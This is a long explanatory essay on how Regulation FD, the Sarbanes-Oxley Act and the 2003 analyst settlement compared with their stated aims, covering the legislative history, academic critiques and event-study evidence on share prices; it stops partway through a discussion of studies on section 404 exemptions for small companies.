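# What post-scandal financial reforms achieved compared with their aims, and the lessons for AI rules

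## The three reforms and what each was meant to fix

Three reforms in the early 2000s changed how U.S. companies and Wall Street banks inform investors. Since October 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD, has barred companies from giving important news to selected investors or analysts first. It is a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates public companies and securities markets. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate accounting and auditing, in 2002 after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The third reform, the analyst settlement, is a court settlement of 2003 and 2004 with twelve investment banks that regulators had accused of slanting their stock research to win banking business. The banks agreed to pay about $1.5 billion and reorganize their research departments. The officials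 behind all three reforms published their reasons at the time, so their aims can be compared with what followed.

### How investors learn about a company

A public company is one whose shares anyone can buy, usually on a stock exchange. Its managers know far more about the business than its shareholders do, and the SEC narrows that gap by making companies publish accounts on a fixed timetable. Companies file a full report each year, called a 10-K, and a shorter one, called a 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters, according to a May 2026 Mondaq summary. That month, the SEC proposed letting them report twice a year instead. Between reports, a company can release news on Form 8-K, in a press release or on a conference call. In the short run, share prices usually move most on earnings, meaning profit for the period, and especially on whether earnings beat or miss what investors expected.

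A company's managers prepare its accounts. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, then tests samples of transactions, examines the company's procedures and gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present its finances under standard accounting rules. The SEC requires audited accounts when a company first registers to sell shares and every year afterward. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators*, the auditor's assurance removes a barrier to the efficient use of capital, since investors can put money into a company without checking its books themselves. But the company pays the auditor, and an auditor who is hard on a client may lose it.

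Few people read a full 10-K. Many rely on sell-side analysts, who work at brokerages and investment banks and publish earnings forecasts, target prices and ratings such as buy, hold or sell. The "buy side" is the pension funds, mutual funds and other investors who use this research. In the 1990s investors seldom paid for research directly. Banks covered its cost from trading commissions and, increasingly, from the fees they earned in investment banking, which means selling new shares for companies and advising them on mergers. A bank could therefore lose fees if its analyst published a harsh report on a company, and the analyst could lose access to the company's managers.

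### Leaks, frauds and flattering research

In the late 1990s many companies told favored analysts and fund managers about their results before they told anyone else. If the news was bad, the analysts' clients could sell before the price dropped, and other shareholders would learn the reason later. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted Regulation FD, compared this practice to insider trading, but insider-trading law did not clearly cover it. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, *Dirks v. SEC*, a tip is generally illegal only if the insider who gives it gains some personal benefit, and a manager who briefs analysts for the company may gain none. The SEC also worried that managers were rewarding friendly analysts with information and excluding critical ones from calls and meetings.

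Nobody knew how common the leaks were. The SEC conceded that it could not measure them, because people leak in private, and it relied on press reports, surveys of company staff and its own staff's experience. It also had nearly 6,000 comment letters, the vast majority from individual investors, who almost all wanted the rule. The letters are good evidence of a grievance but much weaker evidence of how many leaks there were. There was therefore no count from before the rule to compare with a count afterward.

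The SEC proposed Regulation FD on 20 December 1999, according to its *Regulation Fair Disclosure and New Insider Trading Rules* (2000), and the rule took effect on 23 October 2000, more than a year before Enron went bankrupt. The SEC was responding to accumulated complaints about leaks rather than to a single scandal.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Enron had kept debts and bad investments out of the accounts that shareholders saw by moving them into partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief. In late 2001 it corrected several years of reported profits, and that December it filed for bankruptcy. In June 2002, WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term investments. A company subtracts a running cost from profit at once but spreads the cost of an investment over many years, so the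 relabeling made losses look like profits. Arthur Andersen audited both companies, and in 2000 it earned slightly more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit.

Senators saw this as a general problem. The Senate Banking Committee's report on its bill, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), described how the five largest accounting firms had changed. Between 1988 and 1999, accounting and auditing fell from 55 to 31 percent of their average revenue, while management consulting rose from 22 to 50 percent. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, rose from an average of 49 a year in 1990–97 to 150 a year in 1999 and 2000. This does not prove that consulting fees made auditors lenient, since the stock boom of the late 1990s also gave managers reasons to inflate profits. But the committee did have a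 concrete case at Superior Bank in Illinois, where an accounting firm audited a valuation of risky assets based on a method the firm itself had supplied as a consultant. The valuation was too high, and the bank failed.

Analysts were accused of praising shares in public while disparaging them in private. In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, the New York attorney general, released emails from the brokerage Merrill Lynch. In one, its star internet analyst, Henry Blodget, called the company InfoSpace a "piece of junk" while Merrill was recommending its shares. The SEC later made a similar allegation against a smaller bank, Thomas Weisel Partners. According to ThinkAdvisor (2004), that bank had a buy rating on the telecommunications company Level 3 in late spring 2001, when an email from an analyst who covered the company contradicted the rating. Spitzer also sent the Senate Banking Committee a line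 from a management document at a large brokerage: "We are off base on how we rate stocks."

The committee also heard statistics from John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia. One study he cited found that analysts at full-service investment banks made earnings forecasts 6 percent higher than analysts at firms without banking ties, and issued close to 25 percent more buy recommendations. Companies may have chosen banks whose analysts already liked them, but another study he described makes that explanation less likely. It found that, over the long run, companies recommended by analysts whose own bank had sold the shares did significantly worse than companies recommended by independent analysts. Coffee also cited a survey in which 61 percent of analysts said they had faced retaliation, such as threats of dismissal or a pay cut, over negative reports. He described the "booster shot", a glowing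 report that an analyst times for the weeks before a newly listed company's managers are first free to sell their own shares.

### What Regulation FD bans and permits

Under Regulation FD, if a senior official, or an employee who regularly deals with investors, gives "material nonpublic" information to people likely to trade on it, the company must give the public the same information. If the disclosure was intentional, the company must do so simultaneously. If it was accidental, the company has 24 hours from the moment a senior official learns of it, or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens for trading, whichever is later. The rule does not otherwise require a company to announce anything.

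Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably consider it important. The SEC refused to replace that test with a fixed list, but it named items that deserve care, including earnings, mergers, new products and a change of auditor. Its bluntest guidance was that an official who privately tells an analyst that profits will be above, below or even in line with analysts' forecasts has probably broken the rule. Private meetings stayed legal, and managers may still give an analyst immaterial facts, even if one of them completes what the SEC called a "mosaic" that is material as a whole. The SEC wanted to leave room for analysts to draw their own conclusions, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether an analyst made a clever inference or received a hint.

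The ban covers disclosure to brokers and their analysts, to investment advisers and fund managers, and to shareholders who could be expected to trade on the news. Talking to journalists, customers, suppliers or regulators in the ordinary course of business falls outside it. The SEC also wrote in four exclusions:

- people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, accountants and investment bankers
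- anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential
- credit-rating agencies that publish their ratings (the SEC dropped this exclusion in 2010, on instructions from Congress)
- communications connected with most public offerings of new shares, which another law already governed

Many securities firms and lawyers had warned of a "chilling effect," in which companies unsure what counted as material would stop talking and leave the market with less information. The SEC narrowed its proposal in response. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so shareholders cannot sue over a breach of Regulation FD alone. The SEC must also show that the official knew the information was material and nonpublic, or was reckless in not knowing. Companies could still comply by saying nothing.

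Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, said in *Commission Votes to End Selective Disclosure* (2000) that the rule would bring all investors "into the information loop". In the adopting release, the SEC said it expected investors to trust the market more and trading to become cheaper. It reasoned that dealers charge everyone more when they fear that some customers are better informed. It also expected analysts to be more candid once companies could no longer reward praise with private information. The only sizable cost it forecast was paperwork, with about 13,000 companies each making five disclosures a year at a total annual cost of roughly $35 million to $50 million.

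### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

The U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* to "protect investors by improving the accuracy and reliability of corporate disclosures", as the law's long title puts it. President Bush signed it on 30 July 2002, after a summer of hurried drafting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*, some people called it the most far-reaching securities legislation since the laws of 1933 and 1934, which followed the 1929 stock market crash. The Senate committee reported on its own bill before the final text existed, but most of the provisions below reached the final law with little change.

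**Oversight of auditors.** Until 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself, with firms reviewing one another's work. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation with five full-time members, supervised by the SEC. Public companies must pay fees to fund it; the Senate Banking Committee had heard that earlier overseers ran into trouble when firms withheld voluntary funding. Any firm that audits public companies must register with the PCAOB, which can fine it or take away its registration. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The committee wanted inspectors to find weaknesses in a firm's training, procedures and "culture" before they led to failed audits.

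**Limits on consulting.** Auditors may no longer sell certain other services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, recruitment and investment banking. The Senate Banking Committee based the list on the principles that an auditor should not check its own work, act as part of the client's management, or serve as the client's advocate. Several witnesses had asked for a complete ban on consulting for audit clients, but the committee did not go that far. Auditors may still give tax advice, for example, if the client's directors approve it in advance.

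**Independent audit committees.** Section 301 puts a committee of the company's board in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company. This was meant to make the auditor answer to directors who represent shareholders, rather than to managers, who have an interest in an easy audit of their own accounts.

**Signed accounts and internal controls.** Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, that the accounts fairly present the company's condition, and that they have evaluated its controls and told the auditor of any serious weakness. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its financial records accurate and prevent theft and fraud, such as a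 rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also send it. Under section 404(a), managers publish their own assessment of these controls every year. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor gives a separate opinion, though regulators and Congress later exempted smaller companies from this requirement. The most serious grade of flaw, a material weakness, could let a significant accounting error go unnoticed.

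Section 404 resembled a duty that Congress had imposed on banks in 1991. The Senate Banking Committee thought good auditors already tested controls extensively, and it wrote that it did not intend the auditor's evaluation to be "the basis for increased charges or fees". The final Act says the evaluation may not be a separate engagement, but it does not limit what auditors may charge.

**Protection for whistleblowers.** Audit committees must set up a channel for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. Section 806 bars public companies from firing or punishing employees for reporting suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, and lets employees who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and back pay.

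The Act also required conflict-of-interest rules for analysts at every brokerage, including a ban on retaliating against them for negative reports. Analysts at other firms therefore faced new rules in the same years as analysts at the settling banks.

### What the settling banks agreed to

Ten banks settled in April 2003, and a federal judge approved the terms that October (SEC 2003). Deutsche Bank's securities arm and Thomas Weisel Partners joined the settlement in August 2004. Regulators mainly charged the banks with letting investment bankers influence research from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later. They also accused Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney of issuing fraudulent reports. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges.

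The first ten firms paid $1,387.5 million, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). This included $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in repayment of improper gains, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Of the ten, Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, paid the most, at $400 million, and Piper Jaffray the least, at $32.5 million. Deutsche Bank paid another $87.5 million, according to RTÉ's *Deutsche Bank arm must pay $87.5m*, and Weisel paid $12.5 million, according to the Idaho Department of Finance (2004). Together, the twelve firms paid $460 million for independent research.

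The changes to how the banks worked, listed in an SEC fact sheet, went further than the fines. Research and investment banking had to have separate offices, budgets, reporting lines and legal staff. Bankers could no longer evaluate analysts, influence their pay or choose which companies they covered. Analysts could no longer join meetings where a bank pitches for a company's business, or the "roadshows" where it sells new shares to investors. Each research report had to carry a first-page warning that the bank does business with companies it covers. Every quarter, each bank had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and forecasts.

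For five years, each of the ten banks also had to buy research from at least three firms with no such conflict and offer it free to customers. An independent consultant had the final say over which research each bank bought. The SEC said that separating research from banking was meant to keep the pursuit of banking fees from tainting recommendations, the purchased research was meant to give individual investors objective advice, and the published records were meant to let them compare analysts. These duties applied only to the settling banks, and the SEC (2025) has since consented to ending what remained of them.

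### From stated aims to measurable questions

Some of these aims are hard to test as stated. Officials hoped all three reforms would restore investor confidence. Researchers can't observe confidence directly, so they look at things it ought to affect, such as share prices and the cost of trading. Other measures can be counted but are hard to interpret. For example, restatements might rise after 2002 because accounting got worse, or because stricter auditors caught errors their predecessors had missed.

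| Reform | Stated aim | Question that researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation FD | Stop companies from leaking news to a favored few | Do prices and trading still move before public announcements, or around private meetings with managers? |
| Regulation FD | Spread information more widely without a "chill" | Did companies publish more forecasts or fewer, and did earnings news surprise the market more? |
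| Regulation FD | Make trading fairer and cheaper | Did the gap between buying and selling prices narrow? |
| Regulation FD | Free analysts to be critical | Did forecasts and ratings become less flattering, and did they stay as accurate? |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Make company accounts accurate and reliable | Did restatements and accounting frauds become rarer, and did frauds come to light sooner? |
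| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Make audits independent and subject them to inspection | Did clients' accounts improve after the PCAOB inspected their auditors? |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Strengthen internal controls without raising audit fees | What did companies pay for the section 404(b) audit, and do companies that must have one report better than those just below the size limit? |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Restore confidence in US markets | How did share prices respond to news about the law, and did companies become less willing to list their shares? |
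| Analyst settlement | Keep banking fees out of stock ratings | Do banks still rate their own clients more generously than other analysts rate the same companies? |
| Analyst settlement | Give individual investors objective research | Did customers use the independent reports, and how many companies do analysts still follow? |
| Analyst settlement | Let investors judge analysts by their records | Did investors who followed the ratings earn more than before? |

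## How the rules were written, and the charge that they were written badly

Much of the early criticism of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, made before anyone could measure its effects, concerned how Congress had written it. In the best-known critique, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale law professor Roberta Romano reviewed the hearings, debates and votes and concluded that legislators in a hurry had adopted rules that existing research did not support. By 2007 this view was so common that Spence and Prentice (2007) asked how wise "the received wisdom" was in the subtitle of *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*.

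### From Enron to the signing

Congress began hearings on Enron in December 2001, and ten committees eventually held more than forty. The Republican-controlled House of Representatives passed a modest bill on 24 April 2002, by 334 votes to 90, after one day of debate. The bill left the SEC to design a new overseer for auditors and added two services to the list of consulting work that auditors could not sell to their audit clients.

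In the Senate, Democrats had a majority of one. Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted a stricter law but needed some Republican votes, and Republicans on the committee proposed more than a hundred amendments. Sarbanes took until the end of May to satisfy his own party and another month to win over Michael Enzi, the Senate's only certified public accountant, who wanted accountants on the new oversight board. In early June the Democratic leader hoped at best for a vote after the August recess, and opponents thought the public had lost interest in Enron.

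WorldCom's disclosure on 26 June ended the delay. The Senate took up the bill on 8 July, and within days the two parties agreed to limit debate and amendments. Share prices were falling fast, and on 23 July, two trading days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, the S&P 500 index of large companies reached its lowest point of the summer, more than a third below its level a year earlier. The next day, negotiators from the two chambers produced a text almost identical to the Senate's. The leader of the House Democrats called it "an unconditional surrender" by the Republicans. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), the House Committee on Financial Services' record of a hearing, Brad Sherman, who was in the House when the law passed, recalled that it did so "virtually unanimously".

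An election was due in November 2002, and television news was covering the scandals heavily. From January to July of that year, corporate scandals accounted for 77 percent of the business stories on the main evening news programs, up from 11 percent in the same months of 2001.

Still, the process was more hurried at the end than at the beginning. The Senate committee held ten hearings over several weeks, and Phil Gramm, its senior Republican and an opponent of the bill, said that nobody could object to them. Romano criticizes the hearings because none covered an actual draft and none of the 39 witnesses represented a business group.

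### Four provisions and where they came from

Federal securities law had mostly required companies to disclose information, leaving corporate governance, the rules for how directors and managers run a company, largely to the states. Romano focused on four provisions that broke with this division and compared each with the research on it.

| Provision | Before the Act | Studies that Romano reviewed |
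|---|---|---|
| Auditors may not sell certain consulting services to audit clients | An SEC rule of 2000 restricted most of the same services | 19 of 25 pointed to no harm to audits, or to some benefit |
| Only independent directors may sit on the audit committee | Stock exchanges had required this since 1999, with exceptions | 10 of 16 found no gain from full independence |
| The chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts | Executives already signed annual reports, and the SEC ordered the largest companies' chiefs to certify theirs in June 2002 | Two studies of share-price reactions, with conflicting results |
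| Companies may not lend money to their executives | State law allowed such loans, and both chambers' bills merely required disclosure | One study, in which a loan to buy 100 shares left a manager with about eight more |

Three of the four were old proposals. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and Arthur Levitt pressed for a ban while he ran the SEC. He settled for a partial rule in 2000 because the accounting firms had strong support in Congress. Two years later, he and his former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, were among the Senate Democrats' most trusted advisers and already had their proposals ready.

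The ban on loans to executives had almost no legislative history. A former SEC chairman suggested that companies disclose such loans. Sarbanes asked six other witnesses about the idea, and only one wanted a ban. On 9 July, President Bush urged company boards to stop lending to executives. Three days later the Senate turned its disclosure rule into a prohibition, without debate or a recorded vote.

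Senators barely discussed three of the four provisions. Of the 53 who spoke on the bill's main issues, 23 mentioned criminal penalties and 21 the consulting ban, while nine mentioned certification, eight audit committees and six loans. This is good evidence that most senators did not examine the three provisions, but weaker evidence that the provisions were mistakes. Legislators often leave technical provisions to a committee, and a proposal can be sound even if nobody debates it. The age of the ideas is not a defect either. Romano accepts that successful reforms usually recombine old ideas, and researchers had studied these ones because they were old. Her stronger point is that hardly anyone in Congress mentioned the studies. For example, a few researchers had found that having directors with financial expertise on the audit committee mattered more than full independence. The Act requires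 full independence, but it only requires a company to say whether its committee has a financial expert.

### The strongest case: auditors as consultants

The consulting ban was the most studied of the rules, and most of the research was against it. From February 2001 the SEC required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work, so researchers could test whether companies that bought more consulting from their auditors had worse accounts.

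Researchers measured bad accounts in several ways. Some counted restatements, and some checked whether auditors were less willing to qualify their opinions on clients that paid them more. Many used "abnormal accruals". Accruals are revenues and expenses that a company records before or after the cash changes hands. Researchers estimate the level they would expect for a company of that kind and treat any difference as a sign that managers have shifted profit between years.

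Of the 25 studies, 15 found no connection between consulting and audit quality, one found none at the five largest firms, and three found that consulting improved audits. Five found that consulting harmed audits, and one found harm in only one version of its calculations. The most influential of the five, by Richard Frankel and colleagues, linked consulting fees to abnormal accruals. It was the only study on any of the four provisions that a member of Congress mentioned in the debates or the two committees' hearings. The link disappeared when other researchers controlled for more of the factors that affect accruals.

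Field evidence was similar. A panel that the profession had set up at Levitt's request examined 126 audits by the eight largest firms. In 37 of them the auditor had also done non-tax consulting. The panel found no case in which the consulting had damaged the audit, and judged that it had helped in about a quarter of the 37. In 2000 the SEC answered this kind of objection by saying that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". At the hearings in 2002, five of 63 witnesses cited any data on the question, and three of the five opposed further restrictions.

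These findings make it unlikely that consulting was corrupting ordinary audits on a large scale, and the ban's supporters should have had to answer them. But the studies compared companies that had chosen how much consulting to buy. Companies with clean accounts may have been the most relaxed about hiring their auditors as consultants, which would hide some of the harm. Romano raises the same problem about audit committees. An average across ordinary companies may also tell us little about rare disasters such as Enron, and the earliest fee data under the new rule covered the 2000 financial year. Romano acknowledges that much of the research appeared after the vote, though she thinks enough was available to make Congress pause. The ban also had a rationale that the fee studies did not test. The panel itself reported that many people worried about how such arrangements looked, and a market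 depends partly on whether investors trust auditors.

Companies did change what they bought from their auditors. Non-audit work fell from almost 51 percent of what companies paid their auditors in 2002 to about 21 percent in 2005, according to *SOX after Ten Years*, two Harvard professors' review of more than 120 studies (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014). In 2012 the share was still about 22 percent. Some of the drop occurred because the new audit of internal controls raised audit fees, which made everything else a smaller part of the total. But higher audit fees cannot explain most of it. If companies had kept spending the same amount on other services, audit fees would have had to nearly quadruple to produce that drop, and in a January 2004 survey finance chiefs expected the new requirement to raise them by 38 percent on average.

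The law was only one cause, since four of the five largest firms had spun off their consulting arms in 2000 and 2001. The big firms still earn a large share of their revenue from consulting, but they now sell most of it to companies they do not audit. The ban therefore helped to separate auditing from consulting, as intended, though the fee figures cannot show whether audits got better.

### Laws that follow crashes

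Romano treats the Act as part of a general pattern in which regulation follows a fall in prices. Congress first regulated trading in grain futures in 1921, after farm prices collapsed, and it passed the main securities laws after the crash of 1929. The legal historian Stuart Banner found that lawmakers in Britain and the United States in the 18th and 19th centuries regulated securities markets only after prices had fallen. Larry Ribstein, another law professor, gave a reason in his 2003 article "Bubble Laws", which Romano cites. Rising markets make fraud easier, and when the bubble bursts, investors lose their gains just as the frauds come to light, and new regulation usually follows. The economist Oliver Hart likewise wrote in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2009) that regulation often owes more to the public's need for action than to sound principles, and he put both the Act and the response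 to the 2008 financial crisis in this category.

The pattern has exceptions. The crash of October 1987, the largest one-day fall up to then, led to no major law. The pattern also concerns when laws pass, and is little evidence of how good they are. Showing that a crisis makes laws worse would require comparing crisis laws with similar laws from calmer years, and Banner's history suggests there are few of those. Romano does argue that the earlier crisis laws were misdirected, since the securities laws did not revive the economy or the stock market in the 1930s, but that is a hard test for laws that mainly required companies to tell investors the truth.

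### What the defenders answered

Some defenders conceded part of the charge. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, admitted "uneven craftsmanship" and said Congress had not vetted the Act in the usual way. He still thought it had improved how companies run themselves, and he noted that nobody yet had definitive data on whether the costs of particular provisions exceeded their benefits.

Coates and Srinivasan thought the Act had two core aims, to create the PCAOB and to make auditors do more to catch theft and fraud. The second relied chiefly on the section 404(b) audit of internal controls, which became the most criticized part of the law. Romano had set the PCAOB aside as outside her subject, so her "quack" charge, even if correct, does not cover it. Coates and Srinivasan rejected the criticism, made by Romano and others, that Congress had taken over corporate governance from the states.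 Most of the big changes in governance came from stock exchanges rewriting their own listing rules, as Coates had pointed out in 2007, and the loan ban was "relatively toothless".

Coates and Srinivasan's second argument is that the law was designed to be flexible. Congress could not write auditing standards in detail, so it gave that job to the PCAOB and let it revise them. In 2007 the PCAOB relaxed its standard for the internal-control audit after companies complained about the cost. Coates and Srinivasan count this change as part of the original design, so they think a fair judgment of the law has to include later corrections.

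This argument is persuasive for the internal-control audit but much less so for the provisions that Romano attacked. Congress wrote into statute rules on consulting and audit committees that had previously been left to the SEC and the stock exchanges, which can revise their rules fairly easily. The SEC had some power to grant exceptions on audit committees, but it refused when companies asked it to overlook trivial payments to directors. Delegating power to a regulator helps correct mistakes only if the regulator is willing to use it.

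John Coffee, the Columbia professor whose statistics on analysts the Senate Banking Committee had heard, agrees that reform follows crises but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that companies and banks lobby all the time, while investors are scattered and take notice mainly after they have lost money. Reform can therefore pass only during a crisis, and lobbyists weaken the law once the crisis fades. The events of 2000 to 2002 fit the claim that reform needs a crisis well. Levitt's ban failed in a calm year, and the Senate bill was stuck until WorldCom. A legal newspaper reported that the accountants' lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit".

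Evidence for the second half is mixed. The SEC repeatedly postponed the internal-control audit for small companies, Congress made that exemption permanent in 2010, and in 2012 it gave most newly listed companies up to five years before they had to comply. At the 2025 hearing Sherman, a Democrat, said the House Committee on Financial Services had voted to move the PCAOB's work to the SEC without money to pay for it, and that the Senate's parliamentarian had struck out the provision. Yet Coates and Srinivasan found the Act almost intact after a decade, and the PCAOB's budget had grown about three times as fast as the SEC's since 2003. It is also hard to tell erosion from correction, because an exemption for small companies may be a victory for lobbyists or a sensible response to costs that Congress underestimated, and the legislative history alone isn't enough to tell which.

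### Expiry dates and mandatory review

Romano proposed making the four provisions optional, so that shareholders could vote to opt out, or preferably returning most of them to the states. She also suggested that laws passed in a crisis should require Congress to review them afterwards, an idea she developed in later articles. One way to do this is a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless Congress renews it. Legislators could still act quickly, but they would have to reconsider the law once they had evidence and more time.

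Coffee's account suggests why reformers might resist automatic expiry. The renewal vote would come after the public had lost interest but while lobbyists were still active. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes three-fifths of its members, so 41 senators could let a law lapse by blocking its renewal, whereas opponents of a permanent law need a majority to repeal it. A duty to review the law without automatic expiry would avoid that risk, but Congress could ignore the findings. The choice depends on whether the greater worry is that bad rules will survive or that good ones will lapse.

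Either kind of review also needs evidence of the Act's effects. In 2014 Coates and Srinivasan concluded that researchers could estimate its direct costs fairly well, but that its benefits and indirect costs were at least ten times harder to measure. They drew no conclusion about whether it had done more good than harm. If Congress had reviewed the Act after five or even ten years, it would have had a fair estimate of the direct costs, but the benefits would still have been in dispute.

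## Share prices, stock-market listings and investment after Sarbanes-Oxley

Some researchers used share prices to avoid having to add up the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's costs and benefits. A share is worth what investors expect to earn from it, so if a law will cost a company more than it brings, the price should fall as soon as investors expect the law. Other researchers studied whether companies left the stock market, listed their shares in London instead of New York, or invested less after 2002. In both kinds of study, the Act's effects were hard to isolate because it came at the end of a stock-market collapse and applied to almost every large American public company at once, leaving few similar companies for comparison.

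### How an event study works

An event study measures how much a share price moved in response to news, beyond what the general market would explain. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. On the day a Senate committee approves a bill, the market falls 1 percent and the company's shares fall 2 percent. The expected return was −1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −2.0 − (−1.2) = −0.8 percent. If the company was worth $500 million, that is an abnormal loss of $4 million for its shareholders. Researchers average the abnormal returns of many companies, so that unrelated news about each one tends to cancel out, then add the averages over several days or events to get a cumulative abnormal return.

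The method works well for a surprise that affects one company, such as a takeover bid. It is harder to apply to laws, because prices respond only to the part of the news investors had not expected. If a law would cut a company's value by 2 percent, and a committee vote raises the law's chance of passing from 40 to 60 percent, the price should fall by only 0.4 percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

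A law that affects the whole market also affects the market index that researchers use as a benchmark. If the Act had lowered every American share price by 1 percent, the index would have fallen 1 percent too, and the average abnormal return would have been zero. Researchers therefore have to compare American shares with foreign ones, or American companies that the law affects a lot with others that it affects less.

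### The dispute over July 2002

The best-known estimate of the Act's effect on share prices came from Ivy Zhang, an accounting professor at the University of Minnesota. Her 2005 draft, whose abstract is reproduced in the blog post *More on SOX costs* (2005), reported that share prices fell abnormally over the events leading to the Act, and put the loss around the most significant of these events at $1.4 trillion. At a congressional hearing in June 2006, Mallory Factor, whose Free Enterprise Fund was suing to have the PCAOB declared unconstitutional, cited Zhang's research as proof of a "trillion-dollar negative impact". But Zhang had already reduced her estimate. She told the New York Times columnist Floyd Norris that her latest version showed a far smaller effect, and declined to put a number on it (excerpted in The Big Picture's *Read it here first*, 2006).

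The original $1.4 trillion figure should have made people suspicious, because the direct cost of compliance was much smaller. According to an estimate that Coates and Srinivasan cite, companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, spent an average of $5.9 million each on section 404 in its first year. That is about $5.9 billion in total. At a 5 percent interest rate, paying that sum every year forever is equivalent to paying roughly $120 billion today, less than a tenth of $1.4 trillion. Either investors expected enormous indirect harm, such as managers giving up profitable projects, or something besides the Act was pushing prices down.

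In the version published in 2007, Zhang still found a loss, this time estimating the normal return on American shares from foreign shares that did not trade in the United States. The losses were larger at companies with weak shareholder rights, heavy spending on consulting from their auditors, extensive foreign operations or large abnormal accruals.

Other researchers found the opposite. Jain and Rezaee (2006), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley act of 2002 and capital-market behavior*, reported that share prices rose abnormally on events that made the Act more likely to pass and fell on events that made it less likely. They concluded that investors expected its benefits to exceed the cost of complying. Li, Pincus and Rego (2008) also found gains.

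The two sides disagree even about which companies the law helped. Li, Pincus and Rego found larger gains at companies that had manipulated their earnings more, as one would expect if investors thought the law would make those companies' accounts more honest. Zhang found that companies with the most suspicious accruals lost the most. The researchers should have agreed on this if they were all measuring the effect of the same law.

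Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates. Coates and Srinivasan point out that each team drew up its own list of events and judged, somewhat subjectively, whether each event had helped or hurt the bill. Prices swung so widely that summer that moving the dates by a day or two could change the result. On 24 July, the day after the summer's low, negotiators agreed on the final text and the S&P 500 rose by more than 5 percent. A researcher who treats the agreement as the decisive news will tend to find a gain, while one who starts on 8 July, when the Senate took up the bill, will include a steep fall.

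The swings may have had little to do with the Act. Leuz (2007), in *Was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 really this costly?*, re-examined Zhang's dates and found unrelated bad news on several of them. Comparing American shares with foreign ones removes the effect of worldwide news, but not of bad news about American companies. There was plenty of that in July 2002, including WorldCom's bankruptcy.

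Norris asked Zhang about the market's long rise after the fall of 2002. She answered that the rise was probably irrelevant, because prices would already have reflected the law's effects and later changes had other causes. That is a fair reply to anyone who credits the Act with the recovery. But investors could price in only what they could foresee, and in July 2002 nobody knew how far regulators and Congress would later relax the internal-control audit. Even a perfect event study would measure what investors expected of the law that summer, which differed a good deal from the law companies ended up with.

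Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jorgensen (2007), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, avoided some of these problems by comparing American companies with one another. They studied lobbying over the detailed rules for implementing the Act. Investors overwhelmingly wanted strict rules, while corporate insiders and business groups wanted lenient ones. The researchers reasoned that the Act would most affect companies whose insiders had lobbied against strict rules. In the four and a half months before the Act passed, shares in those companies returned about 10 percent more than shares in less affected companies, and they did not lose that gain afterward.

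The companies whose insiders objected tended to be large and profitable, with a lot of cash and few opportunities to grow. Managers of such companies can easily waste shareholders' money, so investors may have welcomed a law that put those managers under closer watch. This is the most persuasive evidence that shareholders expected to benefit. However, nervous investors often move into large, cash-rich companies when a market is falling, and researchers can only partly correct for that by choosing similar companies for comparison. The 10 percent is also a difference between two groups, so it could mean that one gained 10 percent and the other nothing, or that the first lost 5 percent and the second 15.

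### When small companies got more time

The SEC repeatedly postponed section 404 for companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) below $75 million. These postponements created a better test because each came on a known date and helped only small companies, so larger American companies could serve as the benchmark. Zhang found that the small companies gained 1.3 percent relative to others when they got longer to comply. For a company worth $50 million, that is $650,000, a plausible value for the costs it could put off. Peter Iliev also compared companies on either side of the $75 million line and found gains from the postponements.

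Three later studies found the reverse. Espahbodi and Espahbodi (2019), in *The impact on stock prices of deferral and elimination of internal control*, followed small companies through the postponements and the permanent exemption of 2010. The companies' shares lost value over these events and did worse than those of two groups of larger companies. Brown, Elayan and colleagues (2016), in *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers from compliance*, found that share prices fell on 4 November 2009, when news of the permanent exemption came out.

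The third study, *News announcement effects of compliance with section 404 of SOX*, also offers a reason. It measured the gap between buying and selling prices, a gauge of how unequally informed investors are. After news that small companies would have to comply, the gap narrowed and share prices rose. After news of delay, the gap widened and prices fell. Companies' estimated compliance costs explained little of the price changes.

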